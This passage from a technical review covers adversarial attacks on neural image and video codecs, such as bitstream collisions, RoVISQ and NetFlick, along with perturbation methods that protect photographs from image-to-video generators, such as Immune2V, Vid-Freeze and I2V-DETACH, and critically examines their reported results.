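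Liang and colleagues attribute the growth in file size to the intricate patterns the attack creates in the amplification region. But unsuccessful attacks enlarged the files too. On CCA, PGD with the smallest fixed step size produced 5.339 bits per pixel, more than the successful attack. An attacker could try adding file size to the objective, but this would further constrain an already difficult search.

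### A fragile and expensive attack

Even light JPEG compression destroys the effect. Liang and colleagues saved the altered photographs as JPEGs at quality 90, which people can hardly distinguish from the originals, before giving them to the codec. They then repeated the attack with an approximation of JPEG built into the search, so that the attacker could plan for the compression. The table shows the PSNR to the target in decibels, with ε = 0.10 and the longest runs from one random start.

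| Codec | No JPEG | JPEG, attack unprepared | JPEG, attack prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LALIC | 23.2 | 12.2 | 19.9 |
| DCAE | 20.1 | 12.2 | 15.0 |
| CCA | 18.1 | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 21.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 |

The prepared attack still worked on LALIC and to a limited extent on HiFi-VRIC, but it failed on the other two. Many phones and websites save pictures as JPEGs, so an attacker would have to either deliver the altered photograph in a lossless format and hope that nobody converted it on the way, or know the JPEG settings in advance.

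Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is also sensitive to its random starting point, because some starts lead to a dead region near the lazy example, and the search cannot reach the amplification region from there. Mądry and colleagues found that the starting point hardly matters in attacks on classifiers.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. Each of the 40,000 steps on DCAE or CCA encodes and decodes the whole photograph and computes a gradient through both the encoder and the decoder. Liang and colleagues say that attacking a single photograph can take almost as much computation as training a small model. The attacker also needs a copy of the codec, since the black-box methods that Bychkov and colleagues tried could barely degrade a picture, which is easier than making the codec output a chosen one.

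### Different pictures, the same file

*Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (Madden, Dorje and Li, 2025) shows that an attacker can also alter one image until a codec compresses it to exactly the same bits as a completely different target image. The paper calls this a bitstream collision. The receiver gets the target's ordinary reconstruction, and the attack can't be detected from the file because it is identical to the target's.

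Any lossy codec produces some collisions because it discards information. The toy codec from the opening section stores the pixels 52, 54, 90 and 92 as (7, 2), and it stores 10, 94, 50 and 134 the same way. Both sets average 72, and half the difference between the averages of the two pairs is 19 in the first set and 20 in the second, which both round to the stored value 2. Images that JPEG compresses to the same file usually look alike.

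Madden and colleagues attribute the difference to how each codec treats distances. The transforms in conventional codecs preserve the distance between images, so two images that compress to the same file can differ only in the small values that the codec discarded. A neural encoder can place very different images close together. For a simplified conventional codec whose pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, they prove that colliding images differ by at most √2 per pixel. This limit is weak, because two unrelated images in that model also differ by √2 on average. The calculated distance is smaller only when the codec compresses less.

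Madden and colleagues' attack, like Kos and colleagues' latent attack, minimizes the distance between the latents of the altered image and the target. It measures this distance before rounding and stops as soon as the compressed files are identical. Ordinary gradient descent either failed to produce a collision or turned the source image into the target, since changing a patch of the input mainly changes the same patch of the output. Madden and colleagues avoided this with a mask that lets the attack change only every third row of pixels, so the remaining rows keep the source image recognizable.

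They tested two codecs with factorized entropy models and one with a hyperprior, using faces, ImageNet pictures and Kodak photographs at 256 × 256 pixels. The table gives the range of success rates across the three datasets.

| Quality setting | Factorized codecs | Hyperprior codec |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5–33% |
| 2 | 100% | 4–17% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 32–94% | 0% |
| 5 and above | 0% | 0% |

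Collisions occurred only at lower quality settings, where files are small and the encoder discards more. The attack produced none for JPEG at any setting.

Neither PGD nor Carlini and Wagner's attack produced a collision on any codec. The comparison favours the masked attack, which had no limit on the size of its changes, while PGD had a limit of 0.1. But when PGD's limit was raised enough for it to succeed in 5% of cases, its images had an MS-SSIM of only 0.02 with the source. Images from the masked attack averaged between 0.71 and 0.75, so they were recognizable but visibly noisy.

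Madden and colleagues see the greatest danger in systems that compress an image and then sign the file to prove that nobody has changed it. If two images compress to the same file, the signature is valid for both. Anyone who opened the file would see the target image, but a dishonest signer could later present the other image as the original.

The researchers discovered a defence by accident when the attack stopped working on graphics processors that used a less precise number format. Converting parts of the codec to half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, reduced the attack's success rate to zero at the lowest quality setting. They explain that the compressed file is extremely sensitive to tiny changes in the latent.

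That explanation is hard to reconcile with their results on transfer. Between 90% and 97% of the collisions made on one factorized codec also worked on the other, although the two use different layers. No collision transferred between a factorized codec and the hyperprior codec. The two factorized codecs also had identical success rates on every dataset, so an independent replication would be useful. The defence also needs further testing, because Madden and colleagues ran their original attack against the half-precision codecs without adapting it.

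## Attacks on neural video codecs

An image codec compresses each picture on its own, whereas a neural video codec predicts each frame from frames it has already decoded and stores only what the prediction missed. This saves many bits because neighbouring frames are usually alike, but damage to one frame can carry over to the next.

For each new frame, the encoder of a typical codec estimates how things have moved since the previous decoded frame. It compresses this motion, predicts the new frame by shifting the previous one accordingly, and subtracts the prediction from the actual frame. Another network compresses the difference, called the residual. The decoder makes the same prediction from the same motion and adds the decoded residual.

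Codecs usually divide a video into groups of pictures. The codec compresses the first frame of a group, the I frame, like a still image. It predicts P frames from earlier frames, and B frames from both earlier and later ones. Since an I frame depends on no other frame, viewers can join a stream there, and errors from the previous group don't carry over.

### How an error carries over

Suppose a scene stays at brightness 100 and the codec uses each decoded frame as its prediction for the next. Coding the residual removes half of any prediction error. An attack then makes every decoded frame 6 levels too bright. The table ignores the small change to the input.

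| Frame | Prediction | Residual | Decoded, all frames attacked | Decoded, only frame 1 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (I) | none | none | 106 | 106 |
| 2 (P) | 106 | −6 | 109 | 103 |
| 3 (P) | 109 | −9 | 110.5 | 101.5 |
| 4 (P) | 110.5 | −10.5 | 111.25 | 100.75 |
| 5 (new I) | none | none | 106 | 100 |

The prediction and residual columns are for the attack on all frames. In frame 2, the prediction is 6 levels too bright, the residual removes 3 of them, and the attack adds another 6. Without a new I frame, the error would approach 12 levels. The residuals also grow, and larger residuals usually take more bits, so the attack can both degrade the picture and raise the bitrate.

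### RoVISQ

Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues (2023), in *RoVISQ*, made the first systematic study of attacks on neural video codecs. They attacked DVC, which uses only P frames after each I frame, HLVC, which also uses B frames, and FVC, which predicts features instead of pixels. Their attacks had three separate aims. With R for the average bitrate in a group of pictures and D for the average distortion, they are:

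quality attack: maximize D while R stays nearly the same

bandwidth attack: maximize R while D stays nearly the same

combined attack: maximize R + λ · D.

An attacker would choose the quality attack if the victim monitors bandwidth, or the bandwidth attack if the victim watches the picture. The paper's loss function for the first two attacks adds the penalty for breaking the constraint where it should subtract it. This is probably a misprint, since the measured results respect the constraints.

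In the offline version, the attacker has the whole video and computes a perturbation for each group of pictures, so the gradient accounts for the dependence between frames. The perturbation budget is 10/255, and each of 50 steps changes a pixel value by 0.2 brightness levels. The table gives changes in PSNR and bitrate on HEVC class C, a standard set of test videos, averaged over four quality settings.

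| Codec | Quality attack | Bandwidth attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVC | −3.5 dB, +0.7% | −0.01 dB, +99% | −4.2 dB, +85% |
| HLVC | −4.0 dB, +0.7% | −0.01 dB, +103% | −4.2 dB, +96% |
| FVC | −3.6 dB, +0.9% | −0.01 dB, +104% | −4.1 dB, +90% |

The largest bitrate increase on any of the three test sets was 2.37 times. Chang and colleagues think HLVC and FVC are more vulnerable than DVC partly because they use several damaged reference frames, but the differences are small.

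The loss of quality is also modest given the size of the perturbation. D compares the decoded video with the clean original, so it includes any perturbation that the codec passes on. DVC normally reaches 31.2 decibels on these videos, a mean squared error of about 49. If the codec passed on a perturbation of 10 levels in every pixel unchanged, the error would rise by roughly 100 and PSNR would fall by 4.8 decibels. The measured fall was 3.5 decibels, so it doesn't show that DVC amplified the perturbation, as image codecs often do. The design of the perturbation still mattered, because random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels lowered PSNR by only 1.5 decibels. DVC therefore removed most of the noise but let much more of the designed perturbation through.

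### Attacking a live stream

An attacker altering a live stream can't compute a perturbation for frames the camera has not yet recorded. The online version of RoVISQ therefore uses one precomputed sequence of patterns, as long as a group of pictures, and adds it to the stream repeatedly. Chang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this with malware on the camera or by intercepting an unencrypted link between camera and server.

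The attacker also doesn't know where each group of pictures begins. If the patterns start three frames late, the I frame gets a pattern meant for another frame. During training, the researchers therefore shifted the sequence of patterns by a random number of frames, wrapping it around at the ends. They also averaged the loss over many public videos, four quality settings and all three group structures, so that the patterns would not depend on any of these.

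The next table gives results for the online attacks on the same test videos. The six modified codecs are versions of DVC, HLVC and FVC with different numbers of layers or filters. The researchers trained these codecs from scratch and attacked them without using their weights.

| Codec | Quality attack | Bandwidth attack | Combined attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVC | −3.1 dB, +20% | −0.4 dB, +36% | −3.1 dB, +34% | −1.5 dB, +17% |
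| HLVC | −3.1 dB, +20% | −0.5 dB, +47% | −3.8 dB, +43% | −1.7 dB, +16% |
| FVC | −3.2 dB, +20% | −0.6 dB, +42% | −3.4 dB, +36% | −1.6 dB, +17% |
| Six modified codecs, average | −2.4 dB, +19% | −0.9 dB, +31% | −2.5 dB, +30% | −1.6 dB, +17% |
| H.264 | −3.2 dB, +35% | −1.0 dB, +65% | −3.5 dB, +62% | −1.3 dB, +46% |
| H.265 | −3.5 dB, +46% | −1.6 dB, +78% | −3.6 dB, +74% | −1.7 dB, +62% |

The online quality attack no longer keeps the bitrate steady, so someone monitoring bandwidth could notice it. The transfer to the modified codecs is encouraging for an attacker, but these codecs are closely related to the ones used in training.

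Chang and colleagues write that the attack is weaker on H.264 and H.265, which are conventional standards without neural networks, but they report larger losses on these than on the modified neural codecs. Any kind of noise would cause much of the rise in bitrate, and noise alone made H.265 streams 62% larger. These results give no reason to think that a conventional codec would make a service safer from this attack.

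### Viewers and classifiers

Fifty-five volunteers rated the noise in original and attacked videos from 1 (not perceptible) to 5 (bad enough to abandon the service). They gave the original videos a 1 in 82% of ratings. They gave a 5 in 42% of ratings for videos under the quality attack and 61% for those under the combined attack. The volunteers did not see the altered videos before compression, so the ratings don't show how much of the noise the attacker added and how much damage the codec caused.

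Chang and colleagues also attacked systems that recognize actions in the decoded video. Compression removed most of the effect of earlier attacks on video classifiers, which did not account for it. RoVISQ adds the classifier's error to the loss and computes the gradient through both the codec and the classifier. With full access, the offline bandwidth attack misled three classifiers in over 90% of cases, whether targeted or untargeted. On videos of hand gestures, the attack raised the bitrate by up to 2.4 times while changing PSNR by only 0.1 decibels.

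The online attack also transferred between classifiers. Patterns trained on the I3D classifier misled another, TPN, in 71% of cases at the lowest quality setting and 82% at the highest. An earlier universal attack, U3D, succeeded in 7% and 36%. Heavier compression removes more of either perturbation, but it weakens RoVISQ's patterns much less.

### Defences that cost as much as the attack

The researchers tried adversarial training, JPEG compression of every frame before encoding, and a denoising neural network as defences. They report how much each attack changed the defended codec's results, which can make a defence that already harms clean videos look better than it is. The table applies these changes to DVC's results on clean videos, using the offline quality attack for PSNR and the offline bandwidth attack for bits per pixel.

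| Defence | PSNR, clean | PSNR, attacked | Bpp, clean | Bpp, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 dB | 27.7 dB | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial training | 29.2 dB | 26.8 dB | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| JPEG, light | 31.1 dB | 27.8 dB | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| JPEG, strong | 29.3 dB | 26.1 dB | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Noise removal | 29.7 dB | 26.5 dB | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Adversarial training reduced the attack's effect on PSNR from 3.5 decibels to 2.4, but the attacked video was still worse and took more bits than without the defence. Strong JPEG compression and noise removal saved bits under attack but lowered picture quality. Light JPEG compression made almost no difference. The paper doesn't describe adapting the attacks to the JPEG or noise-removal step, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

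Adversarial training need not harm ordinary compression. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Video Compression with Ensembles* (2024) found that training with single-step perturbations improved a learned video codec's trade-off between bitrate and quality. The paper aimed to improve compression and used the perturbations to make the codec less sensitive to rounding. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, trained on much stronger perturbations from all three of their attacks at once.

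### NetFlick's flickering light

RoVISQ changes each pixel separately, which requires access to the digital video. *NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) uses a change that a lamp could produce. It shifts every pixel in a frame by the same amount, set by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The perturbation for a 100-frame video therefore has only 300 numbers.

Flicker disrupts prediction because moving pixels around can't make the whole frame brighter. If one frame is 20 levels brighter than the last, the residual has to carry most of the difference.

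To make the flicker less noticeable, the loss penalizes both "thickness", the size of the shifts, and "roughness", how abruptly they change. A constant shift of +10 levels and an alternation between +10 and −10 have the same thickness, but only the alternation has roughness. The budget was 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, about five times RoVISQ's. The paper calls the flicker imperceptible but reports no test with viewers.

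In the digital tests on DVC, the offline attack raised the bitrate by up to 2.23 times. The paper also reports "distortion up to 25.81 dB", presumably a fall in PSNR. The flicker itself could account for most of this. A shift of 51 levels gives a PSNR of 14 dB even with perfect compression, so a video that normally reached 38 dB would lose 24 dB. Random flicker lowered PSNR by 10.5 dB and raised the bitrate by 1.6 times on average.

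The online attack on unseen codecs raised the bitrate by an average of 2.34 times, more than the offline maximum. This is odd because the online attacker knows less, and the paper doesn't explain it. The attack also misled the three classifiers in 93% to 98% of cases offline and 83% to 86% online.

For the physical test, Chang, Sheybani and colleagues put a Wi-Fi-controlled colour bulb in a room with a camera and made it flicker from frame 75. PSNR fell by up to 6.5 decibels and the bitrate rose by up to 1.6 times. The camera recorded the flicker as part of the scene, so no clean version of the same frames existed, and the PSNR presumably compares the decoded video with the recorded one. If so, the codec caused the 6.5-decibel loss, which makes it better evidence than the larger digital figure. But this was a single demonstration with one bulb and one codec.

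### Measuring damage over time

NetFlick's physical test plots PSNR and bitrate for every frame and compares I frames only with other I frames, since they normally take more bits than the rest. RoVISQ's main results are averages over the first 100 frames of each video, so they can't show whether errors built up within a group of pictures, although the attack was designed to exploit that buildup. Chang and colleagues mention that the damage was worse in frames that differed a lot from their neighbours.

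Average PSNR can hide a badly damaged frame. If nine frames have a PSNR of 32 decibels and the tenth has 12, the average is 30, the same as for ten good frames at 30 decibels each. Averaging the squared errors first and then converting to decibels gives 21.6, which reveals a problem. A plot of quality by frame shows when the damage occurred and whether the next I frame ended it. It would also distinguish accumulating damage from the pattern in image-to-video generators, where *Immune2V* found that a perturbation's effect fades in later frames.

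Bitrate is best reported for each group of pictures. If an attack doubles the size of one group in ten, the average rises by only about 10%, but a live stream with little spare bandwidth may stall at that group. Single frames are too short a unit, since an I frame can be many times larger than the frames after it even without an attack.

Flicker needs a separate measure because each frame can look normal on its own. Warping error measures it by shifting one frame along the estimated motion and comparing the result with the next frame. *Streaming Generative Video Compression with Embedding Alignment and In-Context Propagation* (2026) notes that warping error also depends on the quality of the individual frames, so it should accompany the per-frame scores.

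### The codecs that came afterwards

DVC, HLVC and FVC date from 2019 to 2021, and better codecs have replaced them. The best-known successors belong to the DCVC family, and there seem to be no published adversarial attacks on them. The nearest recent study, *On the Robustness of Neural-Enhanced Video Streaming against Adversarial Attacks*, concerns streams that a neural network sharpens at the receiver. The results of *RoVISQ* and *NetFlick* are therefore dated, and it is unknown how far they apply to current codecs.

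The original DCVC stopped subtracting a prediction from the frame. Instead, it gives its networks features from earlier frames as context, and later versions pass internal features forward along with the decoded picture (*ReLViC*, 2026). *Towards Practical Real-Time Neural Video Compression* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DCVC-RT, which has no separate motion step. DCVC-RT needs 21% fewer bits than the reference software for H.266 and encodes high-definition video at 125 frames per second on a data-centre graphics processor.

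The new design could make DCVC-RT more or less vulnerable. Jia and colleagues found that leaving out motion saves bits at scene changes, which motion can't describe. Motion can't describe flicker either, so flicker might raise DCVC-RT's bitrate less than it raised DVC's. But DCVC-RT relies more on its hyperprior, the second latent that attacks on image codecs exploit to enlarge files. Its hyperprior uses more than 10% as many bits as the main latent, while the hyperprior in earlier variable-rate codecs generally used less than 1% of all bits.

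Errors also have longer to build up. RoVISQ's groups had 10 or 11 frames, while the main result for DCVC-RT uses a single I frame for the whole video. Researchers are still working to keep quality steady over long chains of frames, even without an attack. *Neural Video Compression with Context Modulation* (2025) reports less error propagation over 32 frames than in DCVC-FM, an earlier codec in the same family. According to *USTC-TD* (2024), DCVC-FM introduced training on longer videos and a periodic refresh. These measures might also limit adversarial damage.

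*Semantic-Aware Neural Video Codec for Error-Resilient Low-Latency Transmission* (2026) found that DCVC-RT's quality collapsed even when few packets were lost, which shows how much the codec depends on earlier frames. However, packet loss leaves the decoder with different reference frames from the encoder's, whereas an attack on the input leaves both with the same frames, so the encoder can correct some of the damage.

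DCVC-UF, the newest codec in the DCVC family, encodes a chunk of several frames into one latent and decodes them together (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Ultra-Fast Neural Video Compression*). A perturbation in the last frame of a chunk could therefore damage the first, which can't happen in a codec that only predicts forwards.

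## Stopping a photograph from being animated

Image-to-video generators can turn a portrait into a video of the person doing or saying things they never did. The owner of a photograph can try to prevent this by adding a faint adversarial pattern before posting it, so that a generator produces a useless video from it. Researchers call this immunization.

The owner has to choose a perturbation before knowing which generator a stranger will use, what prompt they will type or how they will process the photograph first. The survey *Image-to-Video Diffusion* (2026) describes *I2VGuard* (2025) as the first study of this kind of misuse and still lists security among the field's open challenges.

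### How a generator animates a still

Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, the generator takes the latent x₀ of a real video, mixes it with random noise,

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · noise,

and learns to predict the noise from the mixture. With aₜ = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the video plus 0.6 times the noise. To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of, say, 25 steps. The early steps settle the layout, and the later ones add detail.

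The photograph and the prompt guide these steps. *Immune2V* (Long, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes for this guidance in Wan 2.1, a large open-source generator that uses a close relative of this method. On the first route, the generator treats the photograph as the opening frame of a video whose other frames are empty. A video encoder turns this video into a latent with one slice for each short stretch of time. On the second route, an image encoder summarizes the photograph and a text encoder summarizes the prompt, and the denoising network receives both summaries repeatedly as it works.

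Inside the network, an operation called attention carries information from one part of the video to another. The network cuts the latent into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture, and computes a query, a key and a value for every token. Each of these is a list of numbers. The score between tokens m and i is

sₘᵢ = qₘ · kᵢ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key lists. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and token m receives the average of all the values, weighted in this way. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *LETHE*, give the example of a face. The query of a token that will show the face in a later frame matches the keys of the face in the photograph, so that token receives the face's values. This is how a person can still look like the photograph several seconds into the video.

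### From edited photographs to videos

Immunization began with still images. PhotoGuard, which Salman and colleagues published in 2023, protects photographs from AI image editors. With E for the editor's encoder, f for the whole editor and δ for the perturbation, the owner minimizes either

‖E(x + δ) − z‖² or ‖f(x + δ) − q‖²,

where z is a target latent and q is an unrelated target picture. The first version resembles Kos and colleagues' latent attack on autoencoders, and the second resembles their attack on the output.

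Long and colleagues adapted both versions to Wan 2.1. The encoder version damaged the start of the video, but the later frames recovered. The full version needed too much memory, so they reduced it to one frame and ten denoising steps. The reduced version had little effect.

### Why the disturbance fades

The empty frames are part of the explanation. The video encoder is causal, so each slice of the latent depends only on frames up to that point. The photograph is the only frame with content, and its influence shrinks from slice to slice, as does that of the perturbation. In the adapted PhotoGuard attack, black frames also followed the target picture. The latents of the photograph and the target therefore hardly differed in the later slices, and the optimizer could do little to bring them closer. Long and colleagues found that the gradients from these slices were negligible.

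A prompt that matches the photograph also repairs the video. In each layer, the network sums its response to the text and its response to the image. If the two agree, they keep moving the unfinished video towards the same content. Long and colleagues decoded the unfinished video at each step and used DINO features to measure its distance from a video made from the clean photograph and a matching prompt. When they combined a photograph of a swan with a prompt about a dragon, the distance grew by about 0.004 per step, and the finished video showed neither animal clearly. When they perturbed the photograph to attack only the encoder and used a matching prompt, the distance shrank by about 0.010 per step.

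Immune2V has one loss for each problem. The first compares the altered photograph with a target video that shows a different picture in every frame:

L₁ = Σₜ ‖zₜ(altered photograph) − zₜ(target video)‖,

where zₜ is slice t of the latent. Every slice of the target now has content, so every slice contributes to the gradient.

For the second loss, the owner first runs the generator on the clean photograph with an unrelated prompt, such as one about a firework, and stores the unfinished latents. The owner then passes a stored latent through the first three blocks of the network under two conditions and minimizes the difference between the outputs h:

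L₂ = Σₜ ‖hₜ(clean photograph, unrelated prompt) − hₜ(altered photograph, fitting prompt)‖.

If this succeeds, a prompt that matches the photograph has the same effect as an unrelated one. PGD minimizes L₁ + 0.125 · L₂ over 500 steps. This takes about 25 minutes per photograph on a data-centre graphics processor, while generating a video takes one minute.

The table gives results for 50 images on Wan 2.1 with a budget of 32/255. Lower values mean stronger protection.

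| Photograph | Similarity of frames to photograph | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.97 | 95.88 | 96.26 |
| Random noise | 81.15 | 95.49 | 96.58 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 73.36 | 93.63 | 95.44 |
| PhotoGuard, reduced full version | 84.23 | 95.12 | 96.50 |
| Immune2V | 73.58 | 91.71 | 93.42 |

Immune2V disrupted the subject and the motion more than PhotoGuard did, but it did not make the video look less like the photograph. Most of the disruption came from the first loss, which lowered subject consistency to 92.12 on its own. With both losses, a fitting prompt still pulled the video back by about 0.007 per step, so Immune2V weakened this pull by only about a third.

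Long and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts video, compare pairs of videos for 30 of the images. It rated the subject less consistent in the Immune2V video than in the clean one in 87% of cases. When Immune2V was compared with PhotoGuard's encoder version, it rated the Immune2V video less consistent in 17 of 30 cases (57%), which could easily be chance.

Smaller budgets were much less effective. At 8/255, similarity to the photograph was 84.41, almost the same as without protection. Subject consistency fell to 93.19, slightly below PhotoGuard's result at 32/255, but Long and colleagues consider both 8/255 and 16/255 too weak.

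A perturbation budget of 32/255 could lower the photograph's PSNR to 18 decibels. Long and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible, but they also had Gemini compare the first frames of the videos, and the results cast doubt on this claim. They say the figures show how often Immune2V's frame looked worse, but their discussion makes sense only if the figures show how often it looked better. On that reading, Gemini rated the immunized frame as more distorted than the clean one in all 30 scenes.

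### Spoil the video or freeze it?

*I2VGuard* (Gui, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had also aimed to spoil the video. Its perturbation combines attacks on the appearance of the frames, the consistency between them and the denoising process. On Stable Video Diffusion, an older generator, the perturbation lowered subject consistency from 95.86 to 91.57 with a budget of about 8/255, while random noise lowered it to 94.93. Long and colleagues describe its gains on the newer CogVideoX as marginal.

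In *Anti-I2V*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) focus on photographs of people. They found that recognizable content appears only in the deeper layers of the denoising network, from about the 27th layer in CogVideoX, while the third layer contains almost none. One of their losses therefore makes the output of the last three layers resemble that of the third. Another moves the network's internal features towards those of an unrelated picture. They change the image's colour channels and its coarse, low-frequency patterns instead of adjusting red, green and blue values directly.

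With a budget of 16/255, *Anti-I2V* lowered a face-recognition score between the video and the photograph from 0.721 to 0.448 on CogVideoX. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison lowered it to 0.554. On DynamiCrafter, an older generator, *Anti-I2V* lowered the score from 0.528 to 0.151. The DINO similarity of the whole picture on CogVideoX fell much less, from 0.828 to 0.722, so the face changed more than the rest of the scene.

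*Vid-Freeze* (Chowdhury, Bala and colleagues, 2025) argues that protection should stop the motion altogether, because a spoiled video can still show who the person is and what the prompt made them do. Anyone who animated the photograph would then get the same picture in every frame.

In Stable Video Diffusion, separate attention layers connect the frames. Chowdhury and colleagues first overwrote the weights in these layers so that every frame took information only from the first, and the videos froze. They then optimized perturbations to push the weights towards this pattern. This worked less well on CogVideoX, whose attention mixes positions and frames, so there they minimized the sum of the squared attention weights instead. Because each token's weights add up to 1, this sum is smallest when the weights are equal. Two weights of 0.5 give a sum of 0.5, for example, while weights of 1 and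 0 give 1. Equal weights would send the same average to every token, leaving little difference between frames.

The table compares Vid-Freeze with the paper's own version of I2VGuard at 16/255, on photographs that produced natural motion without protection. Motion is the average movement between frames, and people rated the protection from 0 to 5.

| Generator | Motion, clean | Motion, I2VGuard | Motion, Vid-Freeze | Rating, I2VGuard | Rating, Vid-Freeze |
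|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.647 | 2.480 | 0.050 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 4.096 | 2.246 | 0.168 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

On CogVideoX, I2VGuard almost quadrupled the motion, while Vid-Freeze nearly eliminated it. A perturbation budget of 4/255 was enough for Vid-Freeze to freeze CogVideoX's videos. Stable Video Diffusion required 8/255 because it adds noise to the photograph, which weakens small perturbations.

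Subject consistency, which cannot detect a freeze, was 0.989 for the frozen CogVideoX videos and 0.990 for the clean ones. The supplement to *I2VGuard* (Gui et al.) excludes static videos from the scoring and lists scenes that become static among the method's failures, whereas the other paper counts a frozen clip as a success.

### Breaking the link to the photograph

*I2V-DETACH* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third criterion, that the video should no longer resemble the photograph. The video can still be smooth and attractive, as long as it shows someone or something else.

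Their perturbation acts on the attention scores. One loss is the average score between the queries of the later frames and the keys of the photograph. The other is the average score among the later frames themselves, with a minus sign:

L = mean score(later frames, photograph) − mean score(later frames, later frames).

Minimizing L makes the later frames draw less on the photograph and more on one another. If a token has a score of 2 with one token of the photograph and 2 with one token of another frame, each receives a weight of 50%. If the perturbation changes those scores to 1 and 3, the photograph's weight falls to 12%. On CogVideoX, the photograph's measured share of the attention fell from 8.7% to 1.5%, while I2VGuard left it at 8.0%.

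To compute these scores, the owner needs later frames before any video exists. Black frames and random noise worked poorly because they had no connection to the photograph. Plain copies of the photograph worked better but were all alike. Lee and colleagues instead copied a version of the photograph that moves a little further from the original at each iteration. This lowered the DINO similarity between the video and the photograph from 70.78 with plain copies to 65.54.

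The next table gives the main results on CogVideoX with a budget of 8/255. EditShield and AdvPaint were designed to protect still images from editing. For the last column, 20 people rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the video reflected the photograph.

| Protection | DINO similarity | DINO similarity after JPEG | Rated resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.17 | not reported | not reported |
| EditShield | 86.09 | 84.37 | 4.34 |
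| AdvPaint | 78.42 | 83.17 | 3.33 |
| I2VGuard | 82.99 | 82.38 | 4.13 |
| Anti-I2V | 82.34 | 83.08 | 4.33 |
| I2V-DETACH | 65.54 | 74.26 | 1.46 |

Before JPEG compression, AdvPaint did better than both earlier video methods, I2VGuard and Anti-I2V, although it was designed for still images. The code for those two methods is not public, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own versions with settings the original researchers gave them.

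DINO similarity can fall for reasons other than a loss of resemblance. The second loss, which strengthens the links among later frames, lowered it to 72.37 when used alone, compared with 78.24 for the first loss alone. Yet Lee and colleagues say that the second loss alone only made the video more dynamic and did not detach it from the photograph. Some of the drop to 65.54 may therefore come from extra movement.

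The human ratings are better evidence that the resemblance was gone. When asked which method protected the photograph best, the same people chose I2V-DETACH about 82% of the time on CogVideoX, 65% on OpenSora 1.2 and 53% on LTX-Video. The study used ten videos per method and generator. It did not include Vid-Freeze, so it does not show whether people would prefer a video of a stranger to a frozen one.

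JPEG compression removed more than a third of the method's effect on DINO similarity. A variant that also adjusts the image's frequency components held up better, with similarity rising only from 63.33 to 66.57. The method worked poorly on some photographs even without compression, changing only the background or overall colour of the video.

#### Other generators and other photographs

The table shows how well the perturbations transferred to other generators, measured by DINO similarity. The last two rows cover 30 photographs, and Luma Ray 3.2 is a commercial service.

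| Generator | Clean | I2VGuard | I2V-DETACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video | 81.04 | 76.36 | 72.30 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 87.30 | 81.02 | 79.07 |
| Wan 2.1 | 92.37 | 86.85 | 83.25 |
| Luma Ray 3.2 | 83.55 | 79.53 | 78.61 |

I2V-DETACH was the strongest method on all four, but it lowered similarity by only 5 to 9 points, compared with almost 24 on CogVideoX itself. On Luma Ray, its lead over I2VGuard was less than one point.

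I2V-DETACH also takes about 10 minutes per photograph and needs 62 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a universal perturbation on 250 images, which an owner could add to any photograph without further computation. On two of their three measures, it outperformed even the version of I2VGuard that optimizes a perturbation for each photograph. It did slightly worse on the third, DINO similarity, scoring 83.54 against I2VGuard's 82.99 (lower is better), although they write that it outperforms I2VGuard.

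#### The opposite use of attention

*LETHE* appeared in the same month as *I2V-DETACH* but takes the opposite approach. It makes the information in the photograph's tokens nearly useless, then makes the later frames attend to them more. Li, Xing and colleagues start from the fact that attention can only take weighted averages of values. If the photograph's tokens have values between 2 and 10, no choice of weights can produce an 11. If all the values were 6, every later token would receive a 6, whether it was meant to show a face or a wall.

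In a test of the idea, the values were changed directly inside a generator. Moving them 20% closer to their centre caused visible flaws in the face, and at 30% the video collapsed into blocks of colour. In the example, a 30% contraction would leave values between 3.2 and 8.8. The owner of a photograph cannot change the values inside a stranger's generator, so the perturbation has to cause the contraction by altering the photograph's pixels. One loss pushes the values of the photograph's tokens towards their average, and another increases the attention those tokens receive.

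Li, Xing and colleagues report stronger protection than earlier methods across several generators, and show that on Wan 2.1 the earlier methods left the person somewhat recognizable even at 16/255. The two attention strategies need not contradict each other, because the video lacks the person's appearance whether the generator takes little from an intact photograph or a lot from an emptied one.

### What each criterion lets through

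| Goal | Methods | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the video | I2VGuard, Anti-I2V, Immune2V | A flawed video in which viewers recognize the person and the action |
| Freeze the motion | Vid-Freeze | A sharp picture of the person that does not move |
| Break the resemblance | I2V-DETACH | A convincing video of someone else, perhaps in the same clothes or room |

*Anti-Prompt* (2026), which protects photographs by weakening the influence of the text, argues for the first goal. It reasons that one glaring error can make a video too unconvincing for such misuse, so average quality scores are a poor measure of protection. That is reasonable if the fake is meant to deceive. But someone who wants to humiliate a person may not need a believable video. The objection from Chowdhury and colleagues then applies, because a distorted video of a recognizable person can still do harm.

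Freezing avoids both problems when it works completely, because anyone who animates the photograph gets back roughly the same still image. But if the freeze is incomplete, the video still shows a perfect likeness with some movement, and a small movement might be enough to fabricate a scene.

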